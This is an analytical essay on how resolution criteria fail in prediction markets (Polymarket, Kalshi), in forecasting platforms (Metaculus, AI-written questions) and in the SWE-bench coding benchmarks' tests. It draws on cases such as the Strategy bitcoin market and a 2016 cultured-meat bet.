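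The case for No is that a market can't settle on information that didn't exist at its cutoff. Galaxy considers this a good-faith argument but points out that it wasn't in the original rule either. One trader who said he had lost $500,000 argued that if confirmation had to arrive by May 31, Polymarket should have closed the market that night. This is only suggestive, since a market can stay open simply because nobody has settled it yet. Cross quotes Polymarket's documentation, under which a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Moving the deadline from the sale to its confirmation seems to change that intent.

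The May contract was a false rejection, since the event happened on time but the question resolved as No. Developers who train forecasting models on Polymarket's results would be including a wrong answer in the training data.

### Would a disclosure expert have written it differently?

Anyone who followed company filings would expect a gap between a sale and the news of it. Strategy's June 1 filing covered the previous six days, so a sale late in that period was bound to become public afterwards. The deadline fell on a Sunday. The company reported its bitcoin sale under "Other Events", a heading for news that companies don't have to report under any other part of the form. The coins sold were 0.0038 percent of its holdings, and a securities lawyer might have warned that such a small sale could stay out of the public record until the next quarterly report.

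On-chain data, the other primary source, show coins moving between addresses, but coins that arrive at an exchange are not necessarily for sale. A few days before the filing, the trader who reported the $500,000 loss had noticed Strategy moving about $30 million of bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase. That was a useful clue, but the transfer was about twelve times as large as the sale the company later reported.

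The snow bet had one date for the snowfall and a later one for reading the figure. Polymarket's rule had only one date. Someone with this source knowledge could have written either of these:

> This question resolves Yes if Strategy sells any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31, 2026. The date of the sale counts, not the date of its disclosure. The resolver will use company filings published by August 31, 2026, and will cancel the question if they do not show whether a sale came before the deadline.

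> Yes if Strategy publicly confirms, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31, 2026, that it has sold any bitcoin since this market opened.

The first version matches what most traders thought they were betting on, but it ties up their money for three more months if no sale is discovered. It also covers a case that Polymarket narrowly avoided. If the filing had given a single total for May 26 to June 2, nobody could have told from it whether the sale met the deadline. The second version settles quickly and needs less evidence, but it is a different question. If a company sold on Saturday and disclosed the sale on Monday, the answer could still be No.

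An expert would probably have written the rule differently, but a careful layperson could also have learned about the delay by reading a few of the company's earlier filings and comparing the dates. The larger obstacle was that no earlier contract had exposed the defect. As long as Strategy didn't sell, every contract in the series resolved to No without trouble, and Polymarket could reuse the template for each new date.

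### Who decides when traders disagree

Kalshi settles its own markets. Each contract names the sources that will supply the result, and Kalshi files the terms with the CFTC. A "markets team" that includes lawyers and former traders decides whether the criterion has been met. The rulebook provides for a committee of Kalshi's board, the Outcome Review Committee, for disputed or ambiguous outcomes. Traders can ask for a settlement but have no formal appeal. A former employee quoted by Front Office Sports recalled making "judge-like settlement decisions on the fly."

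On Polymarket's international exchange, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond of $750, and the result stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must post a bond too. The first objection only restarts the process, but a second sends the question to the holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, who vote over the next 48 to 96 hours, with one vote per token. Polymarket's separate US exchange doesn't use this system, and its own staff decide the result.

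Polymarket's staff also resolved disputes in its early years. The company handed the task to UMA in early 2022, when it settled a case with the CFTC, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The arrangement helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform not subject to US rules.

UMA holders who vote with the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. This is meant to make the truth the safest vote, on the assumption that voters who can't coordinate will each expect the others to report it. But the same incentive supports any answer that voters expect to win. A voter who thinks Yes is correct but expects most tokens to go to No will expect to lose money by voting Yes.

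This gives Polymarket's clarifications great weight. The company presents them as context for voters to consider, and the vote is formally final. But Galaxy says UMA voters treat the clarifications as binding in practice and have never overturned one. Shepstone reports the same finding from another analysis.

Polymarket ran a market on whether President Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, recounts that Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. Yes rose to 96.5 percent after a holder of roughly a tenth of the votes announced a Yes vote on the chat platform Discord. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to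 No.

### Voters with money on the result

UMA holders can vote on markets in which they have bets. The Journal linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, it found at least one voter with a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes.

Devor, writing in the financial magazine Barron's, found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote, 36 involved voters with active bets, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 72 percent and one in five, since 36 out of 50 implies a true rate of roughly 58 to 83 percent. The two newsrooms must have looked at different periods or linked accounts differently. Both relied on public blockchain records, which can miss a voter who bets from an unconnected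 wallet.

Polymarket replied that voters must put up tokens and lose some for incorrect votes, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome whatever bets they hold. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the system counts any losing vote as incorrect. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said that the conflicted votes Barron's identified hadn't changed any result. That may be true by token count, but the count leaves out a large holder's influence on other voters when they announce a vote early, as in the Trump–Xi market. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and attributed the complaints to traders who had lost money.

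A voter with the pseudonym Scout told the Journal that he regularly bet on disputes while voting on them. A vote-pooling service had removed him from its committee in April over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He defended the practice of voting with a bet by saying that voters without one spent "five minutes max" on research. His argument has some force, because people who have studied a question may bet on the answer they believe and then vote for it honestly. Agreement between votes and bets therefore doesn't prove corruption, but these voters can't provide an independent check on their own bets.

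Another criticism is how little it might cost to take over the vote. Shepstone estimates that 51 percent of the tokens would have cost about $22 million early in 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. The estimate doesn't account for the buyer driving up the price, which would raise the cost, or for the many holders who don't vote, which would lower it.

For the Strategy market, though, conflicts of interest explain less than the critics suggest. One side had 98.6 percent of the voting power, and removing every voter with a bet might well have left the result unchanged, because the remaining voters would have seen the same note from Polymarket. Galaxy recommends barring voters from markets in which they have a position, but two of its other proposals would have helped more here. These are to fix the criteria when a market opens and to label each market by whether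 it resolves on the event or on its confirmation.

### How common the disputes are

By late May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes that year, already more than in all of 2025, according to figures the Journal took from the trading service Betmoar. Polymarket responded that only about 0.2 percent of its contracts reach a UMA vote. Both figures can be true because Polymarket runs so many contracts. Bloomberg News' *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted nearly 2,000 contracts that went through the process in a year. If these were 0.21 percent of the total, the more exact share Polymarket gave Barron's, the platform ran about 950,000 contracts in that time. Many questions, such as who won a football game or where the price of bitcoin closed, leave little to dispute.

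A percentage of contracts counts a tiny market the same as a huge one. The 230 contracts that Bloomberg counted for April 2026 had attracted more than $1 billion in trading, or over $4 million each on average. In mid-June, traders were arguing over whether an agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported $345 million in volume in the disputed markets, and *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) reported nearly $354 million a day later.

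The share of contracts in dispute isn't an error rate either. Some disputes end with a correct result, and some wrong results probably go unchallenged because a trader with $50 at stake has little reason to risk a $750 bond. The 0.2 percent figure does show that short criteria can work for a very large number of routine questions.

### Kalshi's claim to cover every scenario

A Kalshi spokesperson told Barron's in May 2026 that the company avoids disputes through carefully worded contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". The claim matters because Kalshi now handles most prediction-market trading. It had 77 percent of volume between November 5 and December 4, 2026, compared with 11 percent for Polymarket's US exchange and 3 percent for the exchange that uses UMA, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket*.

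Kalshi's drafters do not foresee everything. Three months earlier, the halftime contract had contained two incompatible provisions for the scenario that occurred. Shepstone also lists a 2025 soccer market that offered a win for either side but no option for a draw. Its drafters failed to use common knowledge, since every soccer fan knows that matches can end in a draw.

The claim does hold in a narrower sense. Kalshi's contracts give it the right to determine the payouts under its rulebook if it cannot determine a result. A clause like that covers every scenario, including those nobody thought of, but only by leaving the decision to Kalshi, which is how the halftime market ended.

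Another dispute shows that rules may not be enough even when they cover what happens. Kalshi had a market on when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, and on February 28 he died in US and Israeli airstrikes. The market's rules contained an exception for death, and Kalshi settled at the last price before he died. In a proposed class action described in Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Kalshi didn't adequately disclose the exception until after the news had spread, and that people who relied on the plain-language rules expected to be paid. On March 2, Kalshi submitted an amendment that wrote the treatment of deaths into its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

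Comparing dispute counts can't show whether Kalshi's longer contracts work better than Polymarket's shorter ones. Polymarket's proposals, challenges and votes are on a public blockchain, where reporters can count them. Kalshi makes its decisions internally and gives traders no formal way to dispute them, so a badly worded contract there may produce no record except complaints on social media.

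## Forecasting questions that had to be annulled

Metaculus can annul a faulty question without deciding who wins money, because its forecasters don't bet against one another. The share of questions it annuls is a rough failure rate for written criteria, a figure that prediction markets don't provide. In January 2026 a team of AI developers compared that rate with the failure rate of questions written by AI agents.

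### How Metaculus divides the work

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Volunteers elected by users, called Community Moderators, review each proposal, return those that need revision and publish those that are ready. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. The author therefore supplies the subject, moderators can supply much of the drafting skill, and administrators consult the sources when they resolve the question.

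Metaculus normally rejects a question if resolving it would take its staff more than about 15 minutes. This favours criteria that anybody can apply, such as a published figure or the result of a vote. A question on whether a drug had slowed kidney disease "to a meaningful degree" would probably be rejected, because someone would have to read the trial and judge it. Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions. For those it thinks could be in the top 1 percent by impact, it can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people to decide which result best fits the criteria.

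Staff can also repair a question while it is open. If a source named in the question disappears, they look for an equivalent unless the author has ruled that out. They may clarify the wording, preferably early, since changing the meaning later is unfair to people who have already made forecasts.

Metaculus annuls questions for faults that can't be repaired, such as criteria that leave out a case, assumptions that events overturn, and "imbalanced outcomes". A question on whether a government has a secret weapon would be imbalanced, because a leak could settle it as Yes but nothing could settle it as No. The question can only resolve as Yes or be annulled, so a forecaster risks nothing by predicting Yes.

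### Questions written by AI agents

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the AI company FutureSearch wanted a large supply of questions for testing AI forecasters. Their paper, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a system that writes, filters and resolves forecasting questions with almost no human involvement.

A language model with web access turned 2,500 seed texts (2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies) into 14,073 rough ideas for questions. In earlier trials without web research, models had invented resolution sources. They had also asked whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026, which is much the same mistake as the human author made in asking about a Facebook feature that already existed.

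A second agent expanded each idea into a full question with a background section and resolution criteria. Its instructions required a time zone for every date and a start and end for every period. If a term was hard to define, the agent had to look for a narrower event to stand in for it. For example, "war" between China and Taiwan could become either side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The source had to exist by the resolution date, so the instructions ruled out relying on "a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", which may never appear or may not contain the figure.

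Other agents then checked the drafts:

- The quality check asked whether more research would lead to a better forecast.
- The ambiguity check asked whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the result.
- The resolvability check required the agent to open the source, confirm that it was free to read and find the relevant section or column.

A draft needed the top rating on all three. The top rating for resolvability required more than 95 percent confidence that an AI agent could settle the question. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11 percent of the drafts.

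All the questions were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. In January, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth running on Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions where they disagreed. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No and 5 were annulled.

### What the human check found

An expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and concluded that three of them should have been annulled. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed never published the figure. The automatic system annulled only one of the three and resolved the other two as Yes or No. It also resolved two valid questions incorrectly, making four errors in total.

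All three questions failed because of their sources, not because of unclear wording, though three cases are too few to show that the system had mastered definitions. Bosse and colleagues treat the shutdown as an external circumstance rather than a flaw in the question. That is generous, because the same batch included questions about whether a federal shutdown would occur and how long it would last. Someone who worked with federal statistics might have seen that a shutdown could affect the source and named a backup. The other two questions had passed a check designed to catch the fault that led to their annulment.

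Bosse and colleagues estimate from the sample that 3.9 percent of the 1,499 questions were faulty, which would mean about 58 should have been annulled. The system annulled five, so more than 50 faulty questions may have received a confident answer. All five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, which Bosse and colleagues attribute to Gemini's habit of accepting search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

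One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. The Gemini agents looked at the page after the period ended, saw an update date within that period, and resolved the question. But the current page couldn't show what had been there earlier. Depending on its instructions, Claude either recognised this or found archived copies from the right dates.

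Another question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under two specific executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of the additions and concluded that there had been none. That reasoning works for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for entries in a database. The criterion was clear and the source existed, but applying the criterion still required knowing how to use the source.

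### Did the AI's questions beat Metaculus's?

According to the abstract, about 96 percent of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than Metaculus's. The paper's closing discussion describes the two rates only as comparable.

The estimate comes from the sample of 100. Bosse and colleagues start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and then update on the three failures. The average of the resulting distribution is

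(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9 percent,

with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 8.4 percent. They give Metaculus's historical rate as about 8 percent, without a source. That figure lies inside the interval, though close to the top. If the AI's questions really failed 8 percent of the time, a random 100 would contain three or fewer failures about 3.7 percent of the time. Luck is therefore a possible explanation for the lower figure but not a likely one.

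A bigger problem is that the two rates describe different kinds of questions. The AI's questions ran for about three months at most, while Metaculus lists forecasts of ten years or more among its main interests. Over a longer period, sources are more likely to disappear and assumptions are more likely to fail. More time would have made little difference to the two AI questions whose sources never included the figure, but it would have made events like the shutdown more likely to occur before the questions resolved.

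The AI also chose its own questions, so it could drop an idea that was hard to define precisely and move on to the next article. Metaculus rejects proposals too, but its question writers often want to know something in particular and can't replace it with something easier to measure. It is also unclear what the 8 percent covers, because until April 2023 Metaculus used a single label, Ambiguous, both for questions with faulty criteria and for those where nobody could establish the facts.

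The comparison favours Metaculus because its staff can replace a failed source, and nobody did this for the AI's questions. An administrator might have saved the two questions with missing figures by finding another publisher.

Bosse and colleagues asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the AI's questions. The forecasters accepted 75.2 percent, dismissed 16.8 percent as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The printed counts add up to 159, not 149, so the percentages are safer to use.) The 8.1 percent is about twice the estimated annulment rate. Some of the difference may be chance, but we should expect reviewers to reject more questions than are annulled, because they object to any wording that could go wrong, while a question needs annulling only if its wording does go wrong. Polymarket's bitcoin contracts, for example, resolved without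 trouble until a sale exposed the gap in their wording. Annulment rates therefore understate how many criteria have faults, whether people or machines wrote them.

Stronger models made better forecasts on the AI's questions, which is better evidence for its criteria. If the results had been mostly noise, skill would have made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro had a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro also resolved the questions, so if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and resolving, the error would have looked like skill. But OpenAI's GPT-5 also did slightly better than its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, and neither of them resolved the questions.

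Other developers have kept people in the process. For the test set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model wrote 1,000 questions, automatic filters removed some of them, and people reviewed the rest by hand. The first problem listed in the review guidelines was questions with more than one possible correct answer. The developers also had to correct for late reporting, since the answer to a question written from a news article may have been known well before the article appeared.

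### The cultured-meat bet

The terms of a 2016 bet had several kinds of fault in one sentence. Michael Dickens's essay *Where I Am Donating in 2016* compared charities, including one that promotes meat grown from animal cells. In the comments, he bet $2,000 against Buck Shlegeris's $2,800 that by the end of 2021 there would be a restaurant that "regularly sells an item primarily made of a cultured animal product" for less than $100. At those stakes, the bet was worth taking if Dickens thought his chance of winning was above 42 percent.

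Dickens had talked to people working on cultured meat and disclosed this when he offered to bet. The sentence has an event, a price threshold and a deadline, and for four years nobody in the thread questioned the wording. On December 19, 2020, a private members' club in Singapore called 1880 started selling chicken nuggets that were about 70 percent cultured. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) reports that two nugget dishes cost about $17 and that the manufacturer sold them at a loss.

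| Wording | What it left open | Knowledge that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2021" | Whether sales had to continue until then or could stop earlier | Language |
| "a restaurant" | Whether a members' club or a company's test kitchen counts | Language |
| "regularly sells" | How often, for how long and in what quantity | Language, and some idea of how little early producers could make |
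| "primarily made of" | What share, and whether by weight or some other measure | Subject |
| "less than $100" | The size of the portion, and whether a price below cost counts | Subject |
| No source named | Who would record what the restaurant sold | Source |

Two days after the first sale, Linch Zhang agreed to act as arbiter and proposed a working definition of "regularly". The restaurant would have to sell the product for at least three meals a week over four consecutive weeks. Zhang resolved the bet as Yes on February 26, 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) reports that the judge still wasn't certain afterwards that this was correct.

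The new definition was open to dispute as well. At one point the club sold the nuggets only as takeaway, about ten portions a week, at Thursday lunchtimes. That could count as ten meals a week or one, depending on whether a meal means a portion or a sitting. A volunteer tried twice to order some for Dullaghan's team and got none, and by October 2021 the club had stopped offering them. If the bet required sales to be continuing at the end of the year, a Yes resolution would have depended on the club resuming sales by then.

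A cell biologist could have improved parts of the bet. Early products were likely to mix cultured cells with other ingredients, so Metaculus' *When will a restaurant first serve clean-meat products containing ≥20% clean meat* (2019) set a minimum share of cultured meat. It also replaced the menu price with a price per 100 grams. But the word "regularly" caused the most trouble, and anyone could have asked what it meant. The repair required an arbiter whom both sides accepted and no further knowledge of biology.

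Knowing a subject doesn't by itself make someone's predictions clear. Dullaghan collected 273 predictions about cultured meat, most of them from companies in the field and a few from researchers, and found many too vague to resolve with confidence. In 2014 Mark Post, a scientist at Maastricht University and the company Mosa Meat, expected a "commercially viable" product within seven years. It is debatable whether a nugget sold at a loss would count. The people making these predictions were mostly talking to journalists and had no reason to word them precisely, so their record doesn't show how well they could write resolution criteria if they tried.

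### Other faults and who could have caught them

Gil's list distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which have a clear criterion that doesn't match what the asker cares about. One example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to comment, citing national security, and the market resolved to No. The wording was clear, but the question's author also needed source knowledge, such as the fact that a military may not disclose what it has seen.

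*A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet on whether a computer program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. The bettors set the resolution date in May 2019 so that news of a 2018 match would have time to come out, a precaution missing from Polymarket's bitcoin rule. However, they assumed the match would be fair without defining what that meant. DeepMind's program AlphaStar did beat two professionals in 2018, but it may have won by issuing commands faster than a human can, and the list gives the bet's status as "Unclear". An experienced StarCraft player would probably have raised the question of speed.

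A question's author also has to consider who can change the result. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rule compared his account's total tweets at the start and end of the week, so deleting old tweets lowered the count. During a live stream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets, and he did. At least one trader made $30,000 and another lost $15,000. The author could have foreseen this only by knowing how the counter worked and suspecting that a trader might exploit it.

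Gil argues that if an author can't find a clear criterion that matches the real question, it may be better to leave some ambiguity and appoint a trusted arbiter. The cultured-meat bet ended up working roughly this way by accident. Gil also describes ways to find faults before they do harm. A platform can pay people to report them, as Polymarket once did with rewards of hundreds of dollars. Or it can let traders bet on whether a question will be invalid, as the prediction market Augur did, so that a high price for "invalid" serves as a warning to everyone else.

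### Handing the drafting to an AI

Someone who knows nothing about Sri Lanka's loan programme at the International Monetary Fund could take a question about it from the FutureSearch system and expect it to resolve properly. The system did not need a specialist in each subject, because its agents found the facts they needed on the web, including how each institution makes and publishes its decisions. But it still relied on human expertise in writing questions, since people who work on forecasting professionally wrote one set of instructions for all 14,073 drafts.

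Bosse and colleagues didn't test whether an outsider could bring their own question and get back a criterion that meant the same thing. Their instructions prioritized clear resolution and uncertainty over faithfulness to the original idea, and encouraged the agent to move numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome was hardest to predict. This suits a forecasting contest, but a hospital manager who has to plan for waiting times above 18 weeks has little use for a well-written question about 14. The manager can see a changed number just by reading the question, but a changed definition is harder to spot. A question can resolve without dispute even though it no longer answers what the person asked.

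The study also provides little evidence about specialist fields. Regulation and policy made up 22.5 percent of the questions, and most of the rest concerned government, the economy, diplomacy, courts and other news. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news articles favours current affairs over science and technology. The set includes technical questions, such as the number of strong solar flares or the total energy of the Atlantic hurricane season, but for these, a public agency had already defined the quantity and published it on a schedule.

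Cultured meat has no such agency, and *Cultivated Meat Workshop* raises the question of what "cost per kg" refers to. It could mean the cost of pure cell mass or of something comparable to a retail product, with or without the cost of building the plant, and at various scales of production. A summary of expert reviews in *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* recommends that forecasters define the cell types and the cultured share of mixed products, and involve cell biologists.

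An AI drafter could find these distinctions, because specialists have written them down and current models are considerably stronger than those FutureSearch used in 2025. It might still miss a distinction that specialists take for granted, and a non-expert would be unlikely to notice. The annulment rate might not reveal the omission either, because a resolvability check like FutureSearch's rejects questions without a dependable source, and so would tend to discard many of the specialist questions for which a non-expert most needs help.

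## The tests behind a coding benchmark

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 to measure how well AI systems fix real software faults. Its criteria came from specialists, because the researchers reused tests by the developers who had fixed those faults. The researchers collected solved problem reports, known as issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue they kept the report, the code from before the repair, and the tests submitted with the repair. An AI system gets the report and the old code, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests.

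OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark grades a patch. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes all the tests.

The developers who wrote these tests knew the project, the language and the bug. But they only had to confirm that one repair worked, and they were writing for colleagues who could read the repair and ask about it. SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge whether any patch someone might write is correct, which is much harder.

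### How a test for one repair misjudges another

A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, complained that its diagrams left out type hints, the notes in a program about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
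```

The name appears nowhere in the user's report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that a patch can correct the diagrams completely and still crash on this line because its author called the function something else, which makes the failure a false rejection.

A test for Django, a framework for building websites, has the opposite weakness. Django can open a PostgreSQL database from the command line, and a developer had changed how it hands over the password. The test is roughly this:

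```
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

The password is passed in an environment variable, which has to be text, so the developer's repair converts it to text first. A patch without the conversion still passes, because the test password, "secret", is already text, but it crashes if someone's password is the number 12345. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches by AI systems with this gap and counted them as wrong. Those patches could be defended, since the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Whether this was a false acceptance depends on what the issue asked for.

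### Screening by 93 developers

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how far its models could work without supervision, and in 2024 it suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

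Three developers rated each task on whether its report was clear enough and whether its tests might reject a valid solution. A severe rating from any one of them removed the task. They flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear reports and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. With other faults included, the screening removed 68.3 percent. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on the Verified version.

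In one unfair task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI couldn't see. Even someone who knew scikit-learn thoroughly could not have guessed that wording.

### The faults that survived

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It audited the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every task they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 percent.

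In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one implementation, as the pylint test did. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults in one function at the same time. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described fault will fail. A further 5.1 percent had other problems.

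The 138 tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, 16 percent of the 500 would be faulty. The sample also tends to miss tasks with weak tests, because those tasks are easier to pass and so less likely to be listed as failures.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its other reason was that some of the tasks and solutions had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. An overly strict test can therefore pass a memorized solution while failing an original one that works.

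Many faults can survive three reviewers each if unfair tests are common and each reviewer misses many of them. To use invented rates, suppose 60 percent of the original tasks had unfair tests, and each reviewer independently noticed half of these and never flagged a sound task. All three would miss 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, of the unfair ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, 75 unfair ones would remain alongside 400 sound ones, so about 16 percent of the screened set would still be unfair. Real reviewers probably overlook some of the same faults, which would leave more unfair tasks in the set.

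Even a careful reviewer can miss half of the unfair tests, because seeing that a test is too strict requires thinking of a correct solution that the original developer didn't write. By 2026, OpenAI could use o3's failures to decide which tasks to examine more closely. The 2024 screening removed many bad tasks, but expert review worked much better once there were failed attempts to examine.

AI systems have since become fairly good at spotting overly strict tests by reading them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. Where the answer was already known, the pair caught 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of those with sound tests. They flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

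Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the suspect tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. This time 61 percent passed, though some of these patches may be wrong and have passed only because the tests had become too loose. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their corrected scores as upper bounds.

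### Stricter tests and stricter judges

Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests in the same 500 tasks. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for the parts of the code that each repair affected. Then they had it invent subtly wrong patches that passed every existing test, and write further tests to catch them. The 30 leading AI systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. When Yu and colleagues reran these patches with the new tests, they rejected 2,184, or 19.8 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place.

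The number of weak tests researchers find depends heavily on how thoroughly they search. Yu and colleagues exposed at least one bad patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. When they applied the tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), to the same patches, they exposed bad patches in only 10 tasks.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total score. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the leading systems' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points, or about 73 tasks each. Under Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, each of their 30 leading systems would pass between 33 and 60 more tasks. A system's overall score could therefore be roughly right even if many individual results are wrong. The individual errors still matter to a developer who uses such tests in training, because the model learns from each result separately.

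In early 2026, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some of these patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, while others were merely badly written. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

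The adjustment was necessary because the same maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the original human patches, even though the projects had adopted all of them. Expert judgment is therefore also unreliable, at least for deciding whether a patch is good enough to adopt.

The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have accepted. This may not conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's results, because one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent, and maintainers also reject working patches for reasons such as style.

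### Repairing the successor

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. People had written fuller instructions for these tasks, but the tests still came from the projects' history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 percent broken in a separate review.

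The most thorough repair so far came in October from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, sorting each by its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up decides the result whatever the patch does | 228 | 19 | False rejection |
| The tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | False rejection |
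| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Mostly false acceptance |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejection |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

About half of these tasks had faults in the grading set-up. Some scripts ran every test in a project when only a few mattered, which could exhaust the computer's memory. One test never ran because a program it needed wasn't installed, and the grader counted this as a failure. Finding such faults takes language and source knowledge, and someone who understood the software bug perfectly could still miss them all.

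Dan and colleagues searched for faults in two ways. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. Separately, four AI set-ups attempted every task, and a model examined their failures. The attempts revealed 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed. In one, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if the AI couldn't read the application's own name. Two of the set-ups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". This mismatch is easy to miss until an attempt produces "Sample.app".

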